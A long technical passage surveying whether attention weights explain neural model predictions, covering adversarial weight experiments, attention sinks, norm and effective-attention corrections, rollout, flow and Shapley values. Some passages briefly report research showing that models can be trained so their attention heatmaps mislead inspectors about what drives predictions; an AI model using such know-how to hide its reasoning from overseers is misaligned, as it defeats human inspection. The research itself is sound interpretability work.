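Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The result is 0 when the weights are identical and at most ln 2, about 0.69, for a text of any length. It reaches this maximum when α and β fall on entirely different words, because m is then half of α wherever α has any weight and half of β wherever β has any, which makes each divergence ln 2. In "dull predictable film", swapping the weights of "dull" (0.60) and "film" (0.10) gives a divergence of 0.20.

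For many texts, the search found alternative weights whose distance from the original weights was close to the maximum of 0.69. A high weight on one word made distant alternatives only slightly harder to find.

The running example shows why such alternatives exist. With scores of −3, −2 and 0 for the three words, the original weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 give the model a score of −2.40. Weights of 0.40, 0.60 and 0 also give −2.40, although "predictable" is now the darkest word. So do weights of 0.80, 0 and 0.20. The weights must satisfy only two equations, one for the score and one for their sum of 1, so one weight is free to vary in a three-word review and 177 are free in a review of 179 words. Wiegreffe and Pinter make a similar point about tasks with two classes, where the model reduces all its weighted vectors to a single number. They are not surprised that the search succeeded.

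#### The diabetes notes

Hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes were an exception. Shuffling their attention weights changed the output a lot, and the search found only alternative weights close to the originals. For notes without the diagnosis, the search easily found very different weights. Jain and Wallace again point to the few words that signal the disease, because the prediction collapses when those words lose weight.

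The arithmetic supports this explanation. If one word has a score of 10 and all the others have 0, the model's score is ten times that word's weight, so changing that weight changes the output. If all the words have similar scores, almost any weights give about the same output. The results of the experiments therefore depend on how the evidence is spread over a text as well as on how the model uses attention.

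Question answering was partly an exception too. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights considerably affected the answers about CNN stories, and that the search for different weights in such tasks tended to pick another occurrence of the right word. In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, the story is "John travelled to the garden. Sandra travelled to the garden" and the question is where Sandra is. Either "garden" supplies the right answer, but a heatmap that highlighted the first would give a reader the wrong reason for it.

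Mohankumar and colleagues repeated the shuffling in 2020 with recurrent models on four kinds of task, including question answering. According to Bibal and colleagues, this study also found that the outputs changed little.

### Can researchers swap the weights freely?

Wiegreffe and Pinter accept the correlation results but dispute the experiments with changed weights. They object that the model learns to compute attention weights together with everything else, so the weights are not an independent part of it. Jain and Wallace treated the weights as independent and chose new ones separately for each text. They did not show that any single model would produce those weights across a whole collection of texts.

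Ju and colleagues (2021), as quoted by Bibal and colleagues, agreed that a model with altered weights "cannot even be regarded as a trained model". In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) add that nobody would rely on the alternative weights as an explanation, because the model never produces them. Jain and Wallace had themselves conceded that the attention layer might be unlikely to produce their alternatives.

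This objection is stronger against the search than against the shuffling. A search can find a rare combination of weights that happens to preserve the output, while shuffling rearranges the weights at random. If unnatural weights disrupted the model, the output would probably change, so their unnaturalness doesn't explain well why it usually stayed the same. The shuffling results are good evidence that many of these predictions depended little on which words had the high weights, but they don't show that the model could have learned to give high weights to other words.

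Grimsley and colleagues went further in 2020, arguing that attention weights alone cannot be a causal explanation because researchers cannot isolate the link between attention and output from the rest of the model (as reported by Bibal and colleagues). This argument rules out Jain and Wallace's method but supports a similar conclusion.

### Does an explanation have to be the only one?

Wiegreffe and Pinter's other objection is the one behind their defence of plausible explanations: the argument requires an explanation to be exclusive.

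Suppose a review calls a film both boring and badly acted. A model might put most of its attention weight on "boring" even though it would have produced the same output with that weight on "badly". "Boring" still contributed to the actual output. Jain and Wallace anticipated this reply and allow that attention might give sufficient reasons without giving all of them, but they maintain that a model should highlight every plausible reason.

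"Was" is a different case because it is not a second complaint. If the output stays at 0.01 with the weight on "was", the vector at that position probably carries negative information from the rest of the review, and it would be wrong to conclude that the model needed the weight on "waste". Exclusivity is too strict a requirement in general, but this example is still evidence against the usual reading of the heatmap.

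The two sides disagree less on this point than their papers' titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter reject the requirement that different weights give a different prediction only where an explanation just needs to be plausible. They call the requirement well defined for explanations meant to show how inputs lead to outputs. If a model can produce many different sets of weights for the same prediction, they write, analysing attention does not reveal how its inputs lead to its outputs. They therefore still look for alternative weights, but require a trained model to produce them.

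### Four tests on trained models

Wiegreffe and Pinter ran their tests on six of Jain and Wallace's two-class tasks, using the same kind of recurrent model, an LSTM.

#### Equal weights

The simplest test is the comparison with equal weights described earlier. Equal weights made almost no difference for business and world news, and little for posts about hockey and baseball, where F1 fell from 0.942 to 0.934. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that altered weights are no evidence against attention in tasks that do not need it, which leaves four tasks for the later tests. This is a fair criticism of the experiment, but someone who displays a heatmap from a model that does not need attention still has little reason to trust the heatmap.

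*How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?* (2022) describes a related test that replaces the attention weights a pretrained transformer computes for each text with constant weights, averaged over many texts. Performance on six tasks fell by an average of only 8% relative to the baseline, and replacing half of the attention matrices reduced it little or not at all. Performance fell more in the better models, so the result may not hold for stronger ones.

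#### Eight random seeds

Before training, a random seed sets a model's starting values. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight models with different seeds to see how much attention weights vary when no one tries to change them. The weights were surprisingly stable for short film reviews in the SST collection. They varied widely for hospital notes of patients without diabetes, which makes the distant alternative weights that Jain and Wallace found for those notes less remarkable.

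The same variation is a reason for caution about the original heatmaps. If retraining produces a very different heatmap for the same note, a reader can't assume that either one shows what every good model would rely on, although each might be faithful to its own model.

Recent language models can be much more consistent. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares 50 versions of the Pythia models, ten at each of five sizes, pretrained with different random seeds. It uses one overall attention value per token and removes the effect of position. Each version's agreement with the average of the other nine rose from 0.78 for models with 14 million parameters to about 0.95 for those with 160 million, where 1 is perfect agreement.

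Models evidently show considerable agreement of this kind even on meaningless text, so the agreement does not necessarily come from a text's meaning. In another comparison, agreement among Pythia models was 0.83 on real text, 0.72 on shuffled words and 0.60 on random tokens. The gaps are only approximate because the texts differed in length.

#### A simple network guided by fixed weights

In the third test, Wiegreffe and Pinter used attention weights from one model to guide another. The second model was a simple network like Jain and Wallace's averaging models, with no information about a word's neighbours. They trained it with equal weights, weights it learned itself, weights copied from the LSTM, and weights from an adversary, a model they had trained to have unusual attention weights.

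| F1 score | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST reviews | IMDB reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, learned weights | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, equal weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| Simple network, equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple network, its own weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple network, LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
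| Simple network, adversary's weights | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The simple network did better with the LSTM's weights than with its own in all four tasks, although the gain on SST was tiny. With the LSTM's weights, it even did better than the LSTM did with equal weights. These results are Wiegreffe and Pinter's best evidence that the learned weights are not arbitrary.

The test measures how useful the weights are to a different model, so it can't show that the LSTM itself relied on the highlighted words. The LSTM processed the whole text before computing its weights, so the weights can pass on some context that the simple network lacks, for instance by giving "good" a low weight after "not".

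#### An adversary trained end to end

For their last test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained the adversary to copy the original model's predictions while using different attention weights. For each text, training minimised

loss = TVD(predictions) − λ · D(new weights ‖ original weights)

TVD is the total variation distance, and λ sets how strongly training rewards weights that differ from the originals. This training produces one model that computes its own weights for every text, unlike Jain and Wallace's search. The table gives the model's F1 score, followed in brackets by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original weights.

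| Task | No reward for different weights | Moderate divergence | Largest divergence reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.779 (0.10) | 0.775 (0.41) | 0.645 (0.69) |
| Anaemia | 0.936 (0.06) | 0.942 (0.48) | 0.872 (0.69) |
| SST reviews | 0.816 (0.08) | 0.823 (0.51) | 0.811 (0.65) |
| IMDB reviews | 0.906 (0.04) | 0.906 (0.41) | 0.888 (0.69) |

Moderately different weights barely lowered performance in any task. With IMDB reviews, even weights on almost entirely different words lowered F1 by only 0.018. The drop was severe only for diabetes, which Jain and Wallace had also found to be an exception.

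Wiegreffe and Pinter acknowledge that these results support the claim that attention weights are easy to manipulate. But they also found that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text method considerably exaggerates how easy it is, because for the same change in predictions it finds weights further from the originals than a trained model can. For one IMDB review that praises "brilliant and moving performances", Jain and Wallace's method put all the weight on one arbitrary word, whereas the trained adversary still gave several words more than 0.1 each.

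"Attention is not not Explanation" finds further support for attention in how poorly the adversary's weights guided the simple network. In three of the four tasks, they helped it less than the original weights did, and on both film-review datasets they were much worse than equal weights. The exception was anaemia, where the adversary's weights were closer to the original. But the IMDB adversary had an F1 of 0.905 on its own predictions, so a model can evidently classify reviews well while its heatmap highlights words that are of little use to another model.

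### What the dispute left open

Jain and Wallace kept the model fixed but gave it weights it would not have computed. Wiegreffe and Pinter used a new model, with a new encoder, that computed its own weights. Each model's heatmap might be a faithful account of how that model works, since two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. The new model's weights therefore do not prove that the original weights were a wrong explanation.

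Jain and Wallace showed that a prediction often does not require the particular weights in the heatmap. In their experiments, several attention patterns could give nearly the same output for the same text. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) goes further than this evidence when it describes their result as showing that several patterns can implement the same computation.

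Wiegreffe and Pinter established that learned weights can carry useful information about words, and that any claim about alternative weights needs a baseline for ordinary variation. They also write that earlier work had largely not answered the main question of whether high weights on certain inputs lead the model to its prediction. Their own tests do not answer it either, because none changes a particular weight in the original model and measures the effect. In a summary published in AIhub's *explaining machine learning models for natural language* (2020), they caution against a "one-size-fits-all stance" and encourage researchers to test each task and model separately.

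Attention weights are easy to change, which also matters to anyone inspecting a model supplied by someone else. Pruthi and colleagues showed that developers can train models whose attention weights mislead readers about which words their predictions depend on.

### Redistributing attention in large language models

The same question arises for models that generate text. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya tested whether extra attention to function tokens (articles, prepositions and punctuation) would help four such models use earlier text. They added a constant of up to 2 to these tokens' scores before the softmax in every layer and head. At the highest setting, average attention to function tokens five positions back rose by 16% in OPT-1.3B and 24% in LLaMA-3.2-1B.

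| Model | Training-independent runs (seeds) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 10 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | No significant improvement |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 2 | Worse, by up to 5.0 percentage points |
| OPT-1.3B | 5 | Up to 2.8 points better at short distances, up to 1.5 points worse at longer ones, about zero overall |

Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes what a model does but does not control it. In their view, function tokens matter because of the information in their vectors, however much attention they receive.

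This conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The paper confirms the shift only at a distance of five tokens, while many of the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 tokens. The results for both LLaMA models rest on two runs each. The outcome measure is also unclear. The paper reports changes in "degradation", which it formally defines only as the decline of attention with distance, and it gives no separate measure of prediction quality for this experiment.

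Dangal and Shakya also tested how well models retrieve one of four invented names from earlier text. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B ranked the right name first in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. They say this is the opposite of what one would expect from the decline in attention, but attention had fallen less in OPT, the more accurate model, than in LLaMA (82% against 90%). Both models' retrieval improved with distance while their attention fell, which supports their view better, although the spacing between the names also changed.

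#### Interventions that change behaviour

Other interventions on attention have had large effects. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, used nearly the same technique on Llama-3-8B. They added a constant to the scores of the tokens in an instruction, again in all layers and heads. The success rate rose from 69% to 88% for instructions to express an emotion and from 86% to 93% for instructions to adopt a persona. It stayed at 63% for question answering. Another method they tested, SpotLight, forces a minimum share of attention onto the instruction. When asked how it defined art, the model at a strong SpotLight setting expressed sadness as instructed but ignored the question.

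The choice of tokens probably explains much of the difference from Dangal and Shakya's results. An instruction to sound sad can change the whole answer, whereas a comma or "the" usually cannot.

Blocking attention can also have a strong effect when the blocked link carries necessary information. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (2026) reports that preventing the answer options from attending to the passage lowered accuracy on multiple-choice questions by an average of 26.8%. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) describes small models that match closing brackets to opening ones. One layer gives at least 98% of its attention weight to the bracket that has to be closed next. Removing that link made accuracy collapse, while removing a random link lowered it by only 0.014, so the highest weight in these models did mark the decisive input.

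A high attention weight does not guarantee an effect. *Relational Intervention During Functional Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) compares five kinds of message inserted while a model was failing at a task. The kind that received the most attention had no effect on behaviour. Only one kind did have an effect, and it received less attention. The comparison covers only 36 matched cases and one layer, and the researchers observed the weights without changing them.

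In *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared changes to attention weights with changes to value vectors. They gave models a system instruction, which should take priority, and a user instruction that contradicted it, such as one to answer in English and the other in French. Without intervention, the models followed the system instruction in fewer than 18% of cases. Shifting attention towards that instruction raised this to between 58% and 79%.

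Zeng and colleagues then rescaled the value vectors in selected heads, multiplying those of the system instruction by 3.5 and those of the user instruction by 0.25. The models now followed the system instruction in 70% to 92% of cases. This edit changed the output without directly changing the attention weights, whereas Jain and Wallace had shown that different weights can give the same output.

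## Why attention weight and influence come apart

An attention layer's output depends on both its weights and its value vectors, so the weights alone don't determine it. The usual inference from high weight to large influence depends on three assumptions: that a vector's weight determines its contribution to the layer's output, that the vector represents the word at its position, and that a larger contribution has a larger effect on the prediction. Any one of these assumptions can fail while the other two hold.

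### A large weight on a short vector

A long value vector with a small weight can add more to a layer's output than a short one with a large weight. To take this into account, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, rewrote the computation of a transformer head as

output at position i = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ)

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, and f applies the head's value transformation and then its output transformation. Their norm-based analysis measures the contribution of position j as the norm (length) of αᵢⱼ f(xⱼ). A weight of 0.50 on a transformed vector of length 1 gives a contribution of 0.50, while a weight of 0.10 on one of length 8 gives 0.80.

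They applied this to BERT, using 992 passages from Wikipedia. Within a head, the standard deviation of the lengths averaged 22% of the mean, so the correction is moderate for most pairs of words. In the head with the most variation, the lengths ranged from 0.96 to 12.66.

The correction matters most for special tokens. BERT's input has a separator token after each text, and these separators receive very large weights. Across heads and passages, the rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for separators, −0.25 for commas and full stops, and −0.06 for ordinary words. A separator with a large weight therefore tends to have a short vector, and the two factors largely cancel. This explains why Clark and colleagues had found that changing the weight on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions.

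Rarer words also tended to have longer vectors (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weight had almost no relation to word frequency (0.06). BERT evidently reduces the influence of common words by giving them shorter vectors, which a heatmap of attention weights cannot show. Leaving special tokens and punctuation out of the heatmap removes the worst errors, but the heatmap still overstates the influence of words like "the".

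Length alone ignores direction, and two long vectors that point opposite ways cancel each other. Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution weights correct for this.

### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an early example of an attention sink. In models that generate text, the sink is usually the first token, which is often a fixed marker for the beginning of the text. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) measured the share of heads in Llama 3.1 that give this token an average weight above 0.8. It was 46% in the model with 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion.

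Attention sinks depend little on the text itself. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, used a lower threshold of 0.3 and found a sink in 99% of the heads of Llama 3 8B on ordinary text and in 91% on random tokens. Sinks can also occur away from the start. *Attention Sinks in Massively Multilingual Neural Machine Translation* (2026) reports that in the translation model NLLB-200, language tags and punctuation draw the weight wherever they appear, and recommends filtering them out before using the weights for alignment.

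Gu and colleagues also examined how the first token gets its weight. From about the second layer of Llama 3 8B, its hidden vector is far longer than those of other tokens. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) reports a similar jump in length in Llama 2, in the same layer where the sink appears. Yet the first token's key and value vectors are unusually short. It still gets high attention scores because its key points in nearly the same direction as most queries, but it adds little to the output because of its short value vector.

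#### Why models learn sinks

Softmax weights must sum to 1, so a head must assign all its weight even when it has nothing useful to add. Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B whose weight peaks sharply on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise goes mostly to the first token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the first token the shortest, so the head adds little to the output unless the previous token is an apostrophe.

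Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that some tasks leave a model no alternative. In the task studied, each input contains one trigger token. At the trigger, the model has to output the average of the content tokens so far, and at every other position it has to output zero. The proof for a single layer runs roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the model gives substantial weight to content tokens at a position where it should output zero.
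2. Their value vectors must then be close to zero, or the output would not be.
3. The model uses the same value vectors at the trigger, so it cannot recover the tokens' content there, and its average is wrong.
4. A model that solves the task must therefore put nearly all its weight on the first token, which has no content, at every position except the trigger.

This argument depends on the weights having to sum to 1. Ran-Milo shows that attention with ReLU, which turns negative scores into zeros and doesn't impose this constraint, can solve the task with no weight on the first token. Gu and colleagues had already trained language models of up to 1 billion parameters with another kind of unnormalised attention, and no sinks appeared. For models with several layers, the theorem guarantees only that some layer has a sink at some position. It also concerns an artificial task, so it doesn't show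 why any particular sink in Llama formed.

Barbero and colleagues propose that sinks have a broader benefit because they limit how much information tokens exchange. They changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked the effect on the vectors at other positions. The change spread much further when they had removed the beginning marker. They also expected models trained on longer texts to need stronger sinks. Small models they trained on 128-token stretches had almost no sinks, while those trained on longer stretches had many.

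The two explanations are compatible, since an inactive head doesn't mix tokens. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) notes that researchers have confirmed the short value vectors in several families of models but don't yet know how training shortens them. There may be no single cause, since *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) traces the sink in GPT-2 to several components and finds that other models form sinks without one or another of them.

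#### Sinks that do contribute

Some attention sinks have a real effect, so deleting them all from heatmaps would be a mistake. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, 2026) found two kinds in transformers that process images. In the first, the sink's value vector has less than a fifth of the usual length, and setting it to zero hardly changes the model's final vectors. In the second, the value vector has a normal length, and the head adds nearly the same vector to every position. Removing that contribution changes the result. Both kinds appear in a heatmap as a stripe on one token.

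Their evidence comes from images and toy tasks. For language models, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) draws a similar distinction and notes that a sink with a long value vector can dominate a head's output at many positions. Anyone dropping a sink from a heatmap should therefore check its value vector first.

Some models depend heavily on their sink. When Barbero and colleagues removed the beginning marker from a small model that was always trained with it, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

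### Weights that cancel out

Part of an attention distribution may have no effect on the output. In the three-word review, several sets of weights gave exactly the same score. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Identifiability in Transformers* that this happens in transformer heads whenever the text is long enough.

A value vector in BERT has 64 numbers. If a text has more than 64 tokens, some of its value vectors must be linear combinations of others, so weight can move between tokens without changing the weighted sum. The weights must also sum to 1, which removes one more degree of freedom. A text of 128 tokens therefore allows at least 128 − 64 − 1 = 63 independent adjustments, provided they are small enough to keep every weight above zero. Jain and Wallace's alternative weights kept the output nearly the same, but these adjustments don't change it at all, so they don't affect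 later layers either.

Brunner and colleagues propose removing the part that cancels. The null space of a set of value vectors contains every pattern of weights that makes them sum to zero. What remains after subtracting the null-space part is the effective attention:

effective attention = attention − (its projection onto the null space)

In "dull predictable film", the words had scores of −3, −2 and 0 and weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If each word's value vector is just its score, the effective weights are 0.55, 0.37 and 0. The weighted sum is still −2.40, but the effective weights add up to 0.92 instead of 1. Effective weights can also be negative, which makes them awkward to display. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes a variant whose weights sum to 1.

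The example also shows a limitation of effective weight, because an input can have none and still have influence. The effective weight of "film" is zero, but erasing the word and rescaling the other weights changed the score by 0.27.

Brunner and colleagues found that effective attention in BERT differed more from the raw weights as passages grew beyond 64 tokens. In their one detailed comparison, it left out both the separator and the classification token, a special token at the start of the input. Sun and Marasović checked this on five tasks in *Effective Attention Sheds Light On Interpretability* (2021). They used a classifier to sort attention maps by pattern. The patterns included vertical stripes, where many positions give weight to the same token, and blocks, where the weight stays within one sentence.

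| Task | Stripes, raw | Stripes, effective | Blocks, raw | Blocks, effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment (RTE) | 27.9% | 11.5% | 4.5% | 32.6% |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 31.8% | 13.0% | 3.4% | 25.5% |
| Sentiment (SST-2) | 17.6% | 14.6% | 38.5% | 33.8% |

The correction changed the weights a lot for sentence pairs and little for sentiment. Separators and punctuation lost weight, but the classification token did not. Yet that token's contribution is small when measured by Kobayashi and colleagues' norms. Two reasonable corrections of the same weights thus give different results for a token that appears in every input.

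### A vector that represents more than its word

The second step, from a position to its word, can fail even when a head's weights and contributions agree. Translation provides an unusually clear example. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) compared the attention weights of recurrent translation systems with the output of fast-align, a standard program for aligning words. The source word with the highest weight was the one fast-align chose between 72.5% and 78.0% of the time for five language directions, but only 14.9% of the time for German to English.

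In Koehn and Knowles's example from the German–English system, every attention weight is one position away from the expected word, although the translation quality is high. They know of no intuitive explanation, but they note that each vector in such a system carries information from the entire sentence. This makes the pattern possible, because a neighbouring word's vector can supply the information the translation needs.

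Transformers show a different kind of shift. When Kobayashi and colleagues' German–English system has just produced "a" and is about to produce "student", its earlier layers give most weight to "ein", the source of "a". Only the later layers give most weight to "Schüler", the source of "student". The table shows the alignment error rate for the best layer under each reading, where lower is better.

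| Source word paired with | By attention weight | By norm |
|---|---|---|
| The word about to be written | 47.7% | 41.4% |
| The word just written | 29.8% | 25.0% |

Choosing the right target word improved the alignments far more than correcting for vector length did. With both corrections, the alignments were better than fast-align's, which had an error rate of 28.4%. A similar lag might explain Koehn and Knowles's result, though neither study tests that.

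#### How much of a word remains at its position

Brunner and colleagues measured how much BERT mixes information from different tokens. They computed the gradient of each position's vector with respect to every input token, then divided each gradient's length by the sum of the lengths. A token's median share of the vector at its own position was 30.6% after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another token had the largest share at 30% of positions.

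The sentence pairs averaged 58 tokens, so an equal share would have been 1.7%, and a token's own share remains about six times that. Brunner and colleagues could still identify the original token from its last-layer vector 93% of the time, using a learned linear transformation. A position therefore usually remains recognisable as its word, but most of the influence on its vector comes from other words, and shading the word credits it with their influence too.

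#### Attention rollout and attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to trace upper-layer weights back to the input. Since each attention layer adds its result to the vector already at the position, they average the weight matrix W with the identity matrix I, which stands for keeping the old vector:

A = 0.5W + 0.5I

Attention rollout multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers. For example, a two-layer model might read "not good". In the second layer, the position of "good" puts a weight of 0.90 on itself and 0.10 on "not", so "not" seems hardly to matter in that layer's heatmap. But in the first layer, "good" puts 0.80 on "not" and 0.20 on itself, while "not" puts 0.60 on itself and 0.40 on "good".

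With the identity matrix included, the second-layer weights become 0.95 and 0.05. In the first layer, "good" takes 0.40 from "not", and "not" keeps 0.80 of itself. Two paths lead from the top of the model to the input word "not", and rollout adds up their products:

0.95 × 0.40 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.42

Attention flow treats the same weights as pipe capacities. A path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so the two paths carry 0.40 and 0.05, for a total of 0.45.

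| Input word | Second-layer weight | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| not | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| good | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.65 |

The flows sum to more than 1 because the method computes the maximum for each input word separately.

Abnar and Zuidema tested attention rollout and attention flow on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb is singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with a token for unknown words and compared the effects on the prediction with the attention scores. In the top layer, the average rank correlation was 0.29 for raw weights, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow.

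Raw weights from the first layer reached 0.69, almost the same. No mixing has taken place before that layer, so this result supports the idea that mixing makes weights in the upper layers less reliable. It also means that rollout and flow mainly made up for using the wrong layer. On sentiment classification with DistilBERT, all three methods had correlations of about 0.1 with gradient scores, so neither rollout nor flow reliably turns attention into a measure of influence.

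Both methods still leave out the length and direction of value vectors and the small networks between attention layers. The factor of 0.5 is also a fixed guess about how much of the old vector is kept. In models that generate text, tokens can attend only to themselves and earlier tokens, which biases both methods towards the start of the text unless one corrects for it. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention weights combine across layers and cautions that it does not track exactly how the model's hidden vectors change.

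#### Flow and the Shapley value

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, offer a theoretical argument for attention flow. The Shapley value comes from game theory and divides a payoff among players who produced it together. For each order in which the n players might join, it records how much the payoff v rises when player i arrives, and then averages over all the orders:

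φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(earlier players and i) − v(earlier players)]

Suppose either of two sentences is enough to make a review negative, and the payoff is 1 if the review is negative. Each sentence then has a Shapley value of 0.5, whereas leave-one-out gives both a score of 0. A player (here, a sentence) that never changes the payoff always has a Shapley value of 0.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky prove that attention flows are Shapley values if the players are tokens in a single layer and the payoff is the total flow. Blocking a token reduces the total by exactly that token's flow, whichever other tokens are present. Its Shapley value, which is its average contribution over all orders of adding the tokens, therefore equals its flow. They also prove that raw attention weights, rollout and leave-one-out scores are not Shapley values, except in special cases.

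The weak point is the payoff, total flow, which measures attention. The theorem therefore guarantees that a token with zero flow adds nothing to the flow, but not that removing the token would leave the prediction unchanged. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky concede that total flow does not reflect whether a prediction is correct. They say it reflects the model's confidence, but their proof does not use that link. Any list of scores can be treated as Shapley values if the game's payoff is defined as the sum of the scores. Their proof that raw weights are not Shapley values also assumes that other tokens take over a removed token's weight, while their proof for flow holds the flows fixed.

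*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (2022) extends the method to models that generate text and calls its own version of the correspondence trivial. It adds that Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's version may break one of the Shapley rules, because two interchangeable tokens can get unequal shares of the flow.

### Weights without a sign

Even if every vector represented its own word, a weight could not show which way the word pushed the prediction. For example, the words of another short review, "visually stunning bore", could have the same weights of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. If the score now measures how negative the review is, and the three value vectors would change it by 0.1, −3.0 and 2.0 at full weight, the words contribute 0.06, −0.90 and 0.20, for a total of −0.64.

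| Word | Attention weight | Push at full weight | Contribution | Change after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| visually | 0.60 | 0.1 | 0.06 | +0.39 |
| bore | 0.30 | 2.0 | 0.60 | −0.70 |
| stunning | 0.10 | −3.0 | −0.30 | +0.37 |

The darkest word in the heatmap, "visually", contributes the least to the model's prediction. The faintest word, "stunning", has a contribution five times as large, and it counts against the prediction.

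The last column shows the effect of erasing each word and rescaling the other weights. By this measure, "visually" has slightly more influence than "stunning", though it contributes much less, because erasing "visually" frees a weight of 0.60, most of which goes to "bore". The gradient of the score with respect to each weight is the word's push at full weight, which puts "stunning" first. These three reasonable measures order the words differently, but all of them rank "bore" above "visually", while the heatmap wrongly ranks "visually" higher.

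Multiplying each weight by its push fully solves the problem in this example because the model adds up these contributions to get its score. RETAIN, the model for medical records, computes signed contributions in a similar way. In a transformer, however, a later layer may amplify a contribution, cancel it or make no use of it, so the size of a contribution to one layer no longer measures its effect on the answer.

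### Weights that give away the answer

Attention weights can also carry information about the answer themselves. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, call this a combinatorial shortcut. In their extreme example, a model gives high weight to the first word of every positive review and the last word of every negative one. The rest of the model can then classify the review from the position of the high weight, whatever the words mean.

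To see whether models learn such shortcuts, they trained classifiers on IMDB film reviews and added four meaningless tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every review. The query came from the whole review, but the attention layer could put weight only on these tokens and the review's first five words. With simple summing after the attention layer, the meaningless tokens received 68.3% of the weight in positive reviews and 93.5% in negative ones. Almost all of that weight went to "A" in positive reviews and to "B", "C" and "D" in negative ones. With a more complex network after the attention layer, the meaningless tokens received 17.0% of the weight in positive reviews and 85.2% in negative ones.

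The restriction encouraged this behaviour because the first five words of a review rarely show whether it is positive. The query contains information from the whole review, but the model could pass that information on only through the weights. The experiment shows that models can learn such a code, but not how often they do so in ordinary training.

This failure also differs from the others. Moving the weight from "A" to "B" would probably change the prediction, so the highlighted token may well be the most influential input to the attention layer. A reader would still learn nothing about the review from the heatmap, because the words that determined the prediction affected the query and are not shaded. Bai and colleagues' simplest remedy is to train the later part of the model with random attention weights, so that it cannot learn the code, and then freeze it before training the attention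 layer.

### When the highest weight does mark the most influential input

The assumption is most likely to hold under three conditions:

- There is little mixing between positions, so that each vector mainly represents its own word.
- The value vectors have similar lengths and directions, so that each word's contribution is roughly proportional to its weight.
- The output layer is simple, ideally one that just adds up the contributions.

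Models without an encoder meet the first condition. In experiments by Jain and Wallace and by Serrano and Smith, attention agreed better with influence in these models. The first layer of Abnar and Zuidema's transformer also meets the condition.

The second condition depends on what one means by influence. If all three words in a review pushed the score by exactly 2.0, their contributions would be 1.20, 0.60 and 0.20, in perfect agreement with the weights. But erasing any of them and rescaling the rest would change nothing, because the remaining words would give the same average. One can also write the earlier formula for erasing word t in terms of the model's full score s:

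change = αₜ / (1 − αₜ) × (s − sₜ)

Here sₜ is the push of word t at full weight. By this measure, ranking words by weight is correct if their pushes are all about equally far from the overall score. It can also be correct when one word supplies the evidence and the rest are neutral. With pushes of 2.0, 0 and 0, erasing each word in turn changes the score by −1.20, +0.51 and +0.13, and the sizes of these changes follow the order of the weights.

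The conditions can hold at one token and fail at the next, even within a single head. The apostrophe head in Gemma 7B is in the first layer, so no earlier attention has mixed the tokens. When it responds to an apostrophe, it gives the highest weight to the token with the longest value vector, and that token contributes most to the head's output. At the next token, the highest weight may return to the beginning marker, which has the shortest value vector.

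## Sparse, hard and constrained attention

Some researchers have changed the attention layer, or the training around it, so that the weights would explain predictions. They have forced most weights to be exactly zero, passed only the selected words to the predictor, and trained encoders to keep each vector close to its own word. Each change removes one reason why a highly weighted word may have little influence, but usually leaves others.

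### Weights that are exactly zero

Softmax gives every word some weight, so a softmax heatmap never rules a word out. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, replaced softmax with a function that can. Sparsemax takes the scores z and finds the closest set of weights p that are non-negative and sum to 1:

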